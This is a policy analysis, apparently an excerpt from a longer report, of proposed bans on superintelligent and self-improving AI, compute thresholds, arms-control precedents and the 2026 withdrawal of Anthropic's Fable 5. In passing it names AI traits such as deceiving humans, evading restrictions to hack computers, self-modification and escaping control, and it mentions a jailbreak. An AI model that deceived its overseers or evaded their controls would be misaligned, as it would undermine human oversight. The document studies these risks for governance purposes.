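National lawmakers have also tried to draft bans on superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the American bill and changed its main definition within a month.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of an early version of their bill, covers AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that under the bill they introduced on 23 September, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to be covered. The change matters because AI that only matches people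 at many kinds of work may already exist.

Under the newer wording, an examiner would still have to choose the test tasks and decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert. A current model might qualify as superintelligent if 70 of 100 tasks are exam questions and programming problems, but might not if 70 involve managing a shop or a school for a year.

A system also counts as superintelligent under the bill if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for that ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from safer experiments.

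The bill therefore also bans six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include an AI's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to get round restrictions to hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

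A system with just one of these traits would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading companies' current models, and cites the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reckless and intentional violations would both carry criminal penalties, which Sanders and Casar set at up to 20 years in prison.

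The objection is right about the text. Deception alone would cover many systems, since a program that plays poker well has to bluff. Because the bill forbids possession, someone who had downloaded a capable model to a home computer might also be breaking the law. But covering existing systems is a drafting mistake only if the sponsors meant to exempt them. They think current models are already dangerous, and may want some of them withdrawn. According to Roll Call, Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. If the bill is meant to allow some systems, its list of traits needs to set levels, such as how much help with a weapon is too much.

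The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Unlike the pause, the ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent.

### Counting calculations

A compute threshold draws the line by the number of calculations used to train a model, which avoids arguments about what the model can do. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter for each token of that text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

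That model would be legal to train during the American pause but not under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets its limit ten times lower. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without permission. Some models released in 2025 were already over the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

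To enforce the thresholds, governments would track the specialised chips used for training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations but only about a week to pass 10^22. The chip limit would therefore make the upper threshold hard to break in secret, but a small company could still easily break the lower one.

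Better algorithms are a more serious problem. The draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the number needed to train a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B would fall below both thresholds.

| Years after 2025 | Operations needed for the same capability | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
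| 0 | 5 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10^22 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 6 | 6.9 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Governments could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the draft describes as both wrong and impractical.

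Longer reasoning when people use a model is a different problem, because a training threshold doesn't count it. Many models now write out long chains of working before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 operations. If the model instead makes 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each and picks the best, it uses 10^19. The answer may be much better, but the model's training total hasn't changed. A developer can then train the next model on the best answers and get some of the benefit of a much larger training run from a smaller one.

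Counting operations during use would not solve this neatly, because a chatbot answering millions of simple questions might use more computing than a few hundred copies of the same model working on a virus. The draft mostly leaves the use of existing models alone, but it warns that if AI can already do much of the work of AI development, governments will have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By late 2026, AI could arguably do that much of the work.

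To slow the erosion, the draft would also restrict research, adding a boundary based on method. Developers doing medium-sized training runs could use only approved techniques, perhaps from a published list, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Checking techniques against a list is easier than checking a researcher's intentions, but the list would also block harmless improvements, such as a cheaper way to train a small translation model.

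### A worked example: AI that builds better AI

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI that designs better AI, which then designs something better still. In November 2026, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on social media and later suggested a short bill on RSI alone. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the wider superintelligence bill, which uses the phrase once and never defines it, according to Reason.

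Others want at least a temporary ban. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, as Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports from CNBC. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a December proposal for a temporary state moratorium. Any of these laws would need a boundary, and here is how one might read in each of the five forms:

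- **Purpose:** No one may use AI for the purpose of making AI more capable.
- **Designed effect:** No one may build a system designed to improve itself or its successors without human direction.
- **Method:** No AI system may change a model, or the code or data used to train one, unless a person has approved that change.
- **Number:** No developer may spend more than 10^22 operations a month running AI systems on AI research.
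- **Licence:** No one may use AI in AI research without a permit.

The technology would already exist when the ban took effect. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Reason notes that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. The table applies the five drafts to activities that a leading laboratory or a small outside group might carry out.

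| Activity | Purpose | Designed effect | Method | Number | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant fixes a fault in training code, and an engineer approves the fix | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within the cap | Needs a permit |
| A thousand AI agents design and run training experiments unsupervised | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Needs a permit |
| AI writes practice problems for the next model, and staff check a sample | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed within the cap | Needs a permit |
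| AI speeds up a database sold to customers, and the laboratory later uses it to prepare training data | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ten people use a downloaded model to look for better training methods, approving every change | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within the cap | Needs a permit |

A ban on using AI for the purpose of building better AI would immediately stop much of a leading laboratory's work, including repairs that nobody considers dangerous. Engineers could go back to writing training code by hand, but they would have to work out which of their tools AI had helped to make. The ban would also leave a large gap, because faster databases, compilers and chips all help to train better models, and a company can truthfully say it built each of them for its customers.

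The designed-effect version matches the popular idea of a machine that rewrites itself, which may be why it fails to cover so much. The thousand agents could all be copies of an ordinary programming assistant that nobody designed for AI research, so prosecutors would have to argue that the laboratory had designed a new system by connecting them. Replacing "designed to" with "able to" would close this gap but outlaw the programming assistant, which is the same problem that the American bill's first precursor trait has.

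The method version is easier to check because software teams usually record who made and approved each change. But the approvals may not be careful, since an engineer who has to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A rule could require the engineer to explain each change in writing, but AI could write the explanation too. The method version also forbids AI-written training data unless someone approves every item, which would be a heavy burden for developers whose models train on millions of practice problems.

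The numerical version of the limit loosens as models improve. With the 100-billion-parameter model used earlier, 10^22 operations a month are enough to generate 50 billion tokens. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, and we ignore the computing needed to read text, the cap allows nearly 400 agents, so running a thousand would break it. If next year's model could do the same work with a third of the operations, the cap would allow about 1,150, and the same thousand agents would be legal. An inspector would also have to separate AI research from the company's other computing, so applying the cap still requires a judgement about what the computing is for.

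The licence version postpones the choice. An authority could forbid unsupervised experiments and permit supervised repairs, then change the conditions as it learned more. But its first applications would come from companies that already depend on AI for most of their code, while the ten people with a downloaded model might never apply. Refusing all the companies would close much of the industry, so the authority would probably approve most existing work, and the ban would become ordinary regulation.

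Combining the drafts would probably work better than using any one of them. Lawmakers could require a licence only from developers with many chips, and grant it on condition that a person approves each change. Inspectors could then compare the approval records with the computing used, and ask why a laboratory with 50 engineers had approved a million changes in a month. The combined rule would still not cover the small group or the faster database. It would also forbid only unsupervised self-improvement, so a laboratory whose staff approved every step could keep using each model to build a better one.

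## Whether the historical record favours bans on AI capabilities

A well-drafted ban can still fail if governments refuse to adopt it or cannot enforce it. People often cite the same historical cases but reach opposite conclusions about how likely such failures are.

### The case that bans are feasible

Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that people underestimate restraint because they remember its failures. A failed arms treaty may end in a war, while a weapon that nobody built gets little attention. There may also be more cases of restraint than those documented, since governments could have dropped other projects without leaving public records.

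Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than many people expected. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts ten countries that have acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own. Treaties probably helped, but so did alliances. Japan and many European countries had less need of a bomb because the United States protected them.

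Supporters of bans also point out that large training runs are hard to hide, because they need thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in buildings that draw a lot of power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which recommend controlling chips much as governments control uranium. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become no harder than checking past nuclear treaties if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

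Political opinion can also change quickly. In 1946 an American government report proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and run all production of bomb material. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a paper excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, find that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made such ideas respectable, even among sceptics. The support did not last, and the Soviet Union rejected the resulting plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. A disaster caused by AI might create similar support for international control, but governments would have to agree before that support faded.

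For weapons, supporters of bans have a more direct precedent in the laser protocol, which Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies come to rely on them.

### The case that they are not

Crootof (2015), a law professor, replies in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have little in common. She combined her own study of weapons bans with Watts's to list twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Only one, an active public campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

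Governments knew what blinding lasers did, and could use dazzlers instead. Autonomous weapons can do things no substitute can, such as reacting faster than a person or fighting where a person would die. Armies already use some of them, and governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons could change warfare far more than lasers, but concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. Crootof objects that this potential also makes governments less willing to agree to a ban.

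Crootof rightly distinguishes urgency from feasibility. But counting traits doesn't measure how much each one matters, and some of these traits, such as whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, are irrelevant to most AI. Crootof also expects governments to regulate some weapons they will not prohibit.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, because AI is closer to electricity than to a particular weapon. Such a ban would be less clear than a ban on gas. It would be more like a promise in the 1890s to fight without any industrial technology, which would have left unclear whether trains could carry troops. Governments of that period did agree to limit particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, and some of those limits lasted. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect limits on specific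 military uses of AI to have a better chance.

Complete bans have usually lasted longer than complicated rules about use, but a complete ban on something as broad as AI is out of reach. Advance bans have done better when they referred to a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details, such as a compute threshold for AI, go out of date.

Another objection is that a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in earlier weapons. Once a country can destroy an attacker in return, more nuclear warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A country that expected a permanent advantage would have little reason to give up the race, even if it could be sure its rivals would stop too.

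Software is also easy to copy. Vermeer describes how the United States tried for years to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Its export controls did not stop people from sharing encryption methods and programs, and American free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could restrict them at all. Encryption is a good comparison for a finished AI model that anyone can download, but a poor one for training a leading model, which takes far more hardware than writing an encryption program.

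Maas shares some of these doubts. Many of the abandoned projects in the collection would have taken years to produce anything useful, belonged to a single institution or faced public hostility. By contrast, many AI companies are competing, and they can sell each new model while they work on the next.

### Three capabilities compared

The four explanations for why bans hold lead to different conclusions about different kinds of AI. The table applies them to superintelligence, AI that designs pathogens, and AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

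| Explanation | Superintelligence | AI that designs pathogens | AI that makes sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Unfavourable while leading developers expect to control it | Favourable for most governments, but laboratories want the same biology for medicine | Favourable for lawmakers, unfavourable for many users |
| Detection | Fairly good for large training runs | Poor until someone orders DNA or starts laboratory work | Good once an image circulates, poor before that |
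| Stigma | Weak among the companies trying to build it | Strong | Strong, but less effective against anonymous users |
| Bottleneck | Strong while training needs many advanced chips | Weak once people can download a capable model | Almost none for making images, some for spreading them |

### Who wants each capability

On the low-demand view, superintelligence is the hardest of the three to ban, because governments and companies hope it will bring them great wealth and power. As with airships in 1907, a country that has fallen behind may want a ban more than the leader does. But demand also depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the American and Chinese governments both concluded that it would escape its makers, neither would see any gain in building it first. The low-demand view therefore predicts that a ban would fail only while they believe they could control it.

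Fear of each other might also lead countries to accept limits on AI. Hatz describes an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with each country threatening to sabotage the other's data centres if it races ahead. This would work only if each country could detect a dangerous project before it was finished, and if the threat did not start a war.

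The low-demand view is more encouraging for pathogens. Nearly every government has already renounced biological weapons, and most never planned to acquire any. But the knowledge involved could also help laboratories develop treatments. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that four leading AI companies disclosed in summer 2025 that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. A ban on designing a more dangerous virus would therefore sacrifice far fewer benefits than a ban on models with knowledge of viruses.

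Low demand among governments is also less reassuring here than for other weapons. A landmine ban still prevents many injuries if 189 countries give up the mines and one keeps them, whereas a ban on making contagious viruses may protect no one if just one in a thousand of the groups able to make one does so.

Sexual images are a different case because the people who want them don't make the rules. Lawmakers lose nothing by banning the images, and large companies make little of their money from them. We should therefore expect governments to pass bans easily and many users to break them. European negotiators agreed on a ban about four months after the Grok scandal, which fits the first of these predictions.

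### Better monitoring and better spying

Inspectors can look for large training runs, but they may learn too much in the process. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections can ruin a deal by revealing military secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that this problem can be self-reinforcing with AI.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size. Both could keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other. To check the declarations, monitors might ask how many chips each data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and how its best laboratory organises its work.

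Even if compliance reports contained only the word "complied", someone who collected them for a year might work out when a laboratory runs its largest experiments, especially by combining the reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. AI makes this analysis easier, and a rival could store the data until it had better AI. Better tools for finding secret training runs therefore also make it easier to spy on permitted ones.

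Each government would respond by handing over less data, which would leave its rival less certain that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could use this uncertainty to demand more access, and the fear of spying would grow again. Something like this happened in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement, not a scientific one, about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

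Daley's argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much computing records would reveal to a hostile government. Negotiators also broke this kind of deadlock in the 1987 missile treaty, with the factory sensor. Daley wants AI monitoring to reveal as little as that sensor did, and wants the inspected country to be able to check exactly what information left the building. He considers it unproven that such monitoring would withstand a determined state.

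He suggests that governments, laboratories and chip makers start testing such systems before anyone negotiates a treaty. Experts spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and AI is changing much too fast for that. The systems would also have to detect a forbidden run during training, because it would be too late once someone had copied the finished model.

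None of this would do much to detect pathogen design. A company can scan the requests people send to models on its own servers, but nobody else sees what a person does with a downloaded model at home. Outsiders are more likely to notice when the person orders DNA or buys laboratory equipment, but even then the purchase may look like ordinary research.

Sexual images raise almost none of the difficulties Daley describes, since police can investigate them without inspecting a rival country's data centres. Victims and websites often find the images themselves, but by then the harm has begun, and it can be hard to trace whoever made them.

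### Whether opposition has become stigma

Many people already oppose superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Such a prohibition would be a moratorium with no end date. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

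The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until scientists had shown it to be safe, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute wants a ban, so it had a reason to choose questions that would produce this result. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

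The opposition these surveys measure is not yet stigma. Many officers found gas disreputable, and that stigma kept armies from preparing for gas warfare. AI companies, by contrast, advertise their ambition to build superintelligence, and in 2025 Meta named a research division after it. Campaigners have no victims to point to and no older taboo that clearly fits. Public hostility could still make politicians act, as it did with blinding lasers, but the Pentagon had much less invested in those weapons than it has in AI.

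Biological weapons already carry a strong stigma, so campaigners against AI-designed pathogens don't have to create one. Companies describe their models' skill in this area as a danger they are trying to contain, and none sells a product for making viruses deadlier. Stigma is unlikely to deter a terrorist, but it can influence scientists, investors and suppliers whose help the terrorist might need.

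A rule against making sexual images of people without their consent is easy to state, and campaigners can point to real victims. A well-known company risks its reputation if it breaks that rule, but a teenager using an anonymous account may not feel the same pressure.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States tested the bottleneck explanation in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a system for companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead.

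Late that afternoon it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare notes that the United States had applied such controls to the chips that train AI, but never before to a model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By the company's account, the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied, but argued that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent legal process.

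The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a model a question receives an answer but not the model itself, so it is unclear what the company has exported. The Commerce Department's letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. At least one company had sued by 23 June.

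The models returned before a court had to settle the matter. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and by the next day the company had restored worldwide access to Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice, though by October the government had still not published its rules.

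The episode shows that a government can remove a leading model from the market within hours, as long as one company keeps the only copies. It is weaker evidence about whether a category ban would work, because the order covered two models from one company, left competing models on sale and lasted less than three weeks. The order also did not require anyone to delete a model or stop training the next one.

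### How long a bottleneck lasts

The day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which means that it published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) warns that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. An order to Z.ai could not have removed GLM-5.2 from its users' computers.

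Open-weight models are usually several months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's servers. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In October it estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

The estimate depends on the test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what it can do.

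Suppose a closed model first becomes able to design a dangerous virus in January, and its developer blocks public access to that ability. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, people could download a comparable model between May and November. A government could use those months to prepare vaccines or tighten checks on DNA orders. It could prevent the release only by stopping every capable developer, including those in China, from publishing such a model. Companies that make DNA to order would then be a more lasting bottleneck than the AI, because a design has to be made into a physical virus before it can infect anyone.

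The bottleneck is strongest for superintelligence, because no one has yet trained a model that others could download. The companies most likely to build one depend on a small number of chip makers. But the shogun's control over gunsmiths lasted only until foreign fleets arrived, and the United States already has a rival in China, which has advanced AI companies. Without China's agreement, the United States could slow its own companies but could not prevent superintelligence worldwide.

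The bottleneck has largely gone for AI-generated sexual images, because people can already run image generators on home computers and a new law will not erase their copies. Governments can still pressure app stores, payment companies and the websites where the images spread. That would make casual abuse less common, which is worthwhile even if determined users carry on.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

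Most of the recent debate about precedent has been about nuclear weapons, which differ from AI in several important ways.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Everyday use | Almost none | Widespread |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Disputed forecasts and smaller harms |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium, plutonium and test explosions | Chips and data centres |
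| Copying | Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium | A finished model costs almost nothing to copy |

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also show what is unlikely to work. For example, many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and others have explained why software would be much harder to inspect than uranium.

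This defence is reasonable, but the review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so writers who thought the comparison worthless were unlikely to appear. We also can't rerun the nuclear age without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built the bomb.

Vermeer matches different kinds of AI with different precedents. Nuclear controls might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can track, which would include superintelligence if it needs huge data centres. AI that is dangerous but widely accessible is closer to genetic engineering. That comparison fits AI for pathogen design, but it offers little reassurance. The 1974 pause worked in a small community of scientists who mostly agreed about the risks, and no such community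 controls who can download a model.

The closest precedent can also change as the technology does. If better methods made it possible to train a superintelligence on a few hundred chips, controls on encryption would become a better guide than nuclear controls. Hatz notes that AI may be developing faster than researchers can study the precedents. The joint tests that Daley proposes would provide better evidence on whether governments can monitor computing without spying on each other than any further comparison with uranium would.
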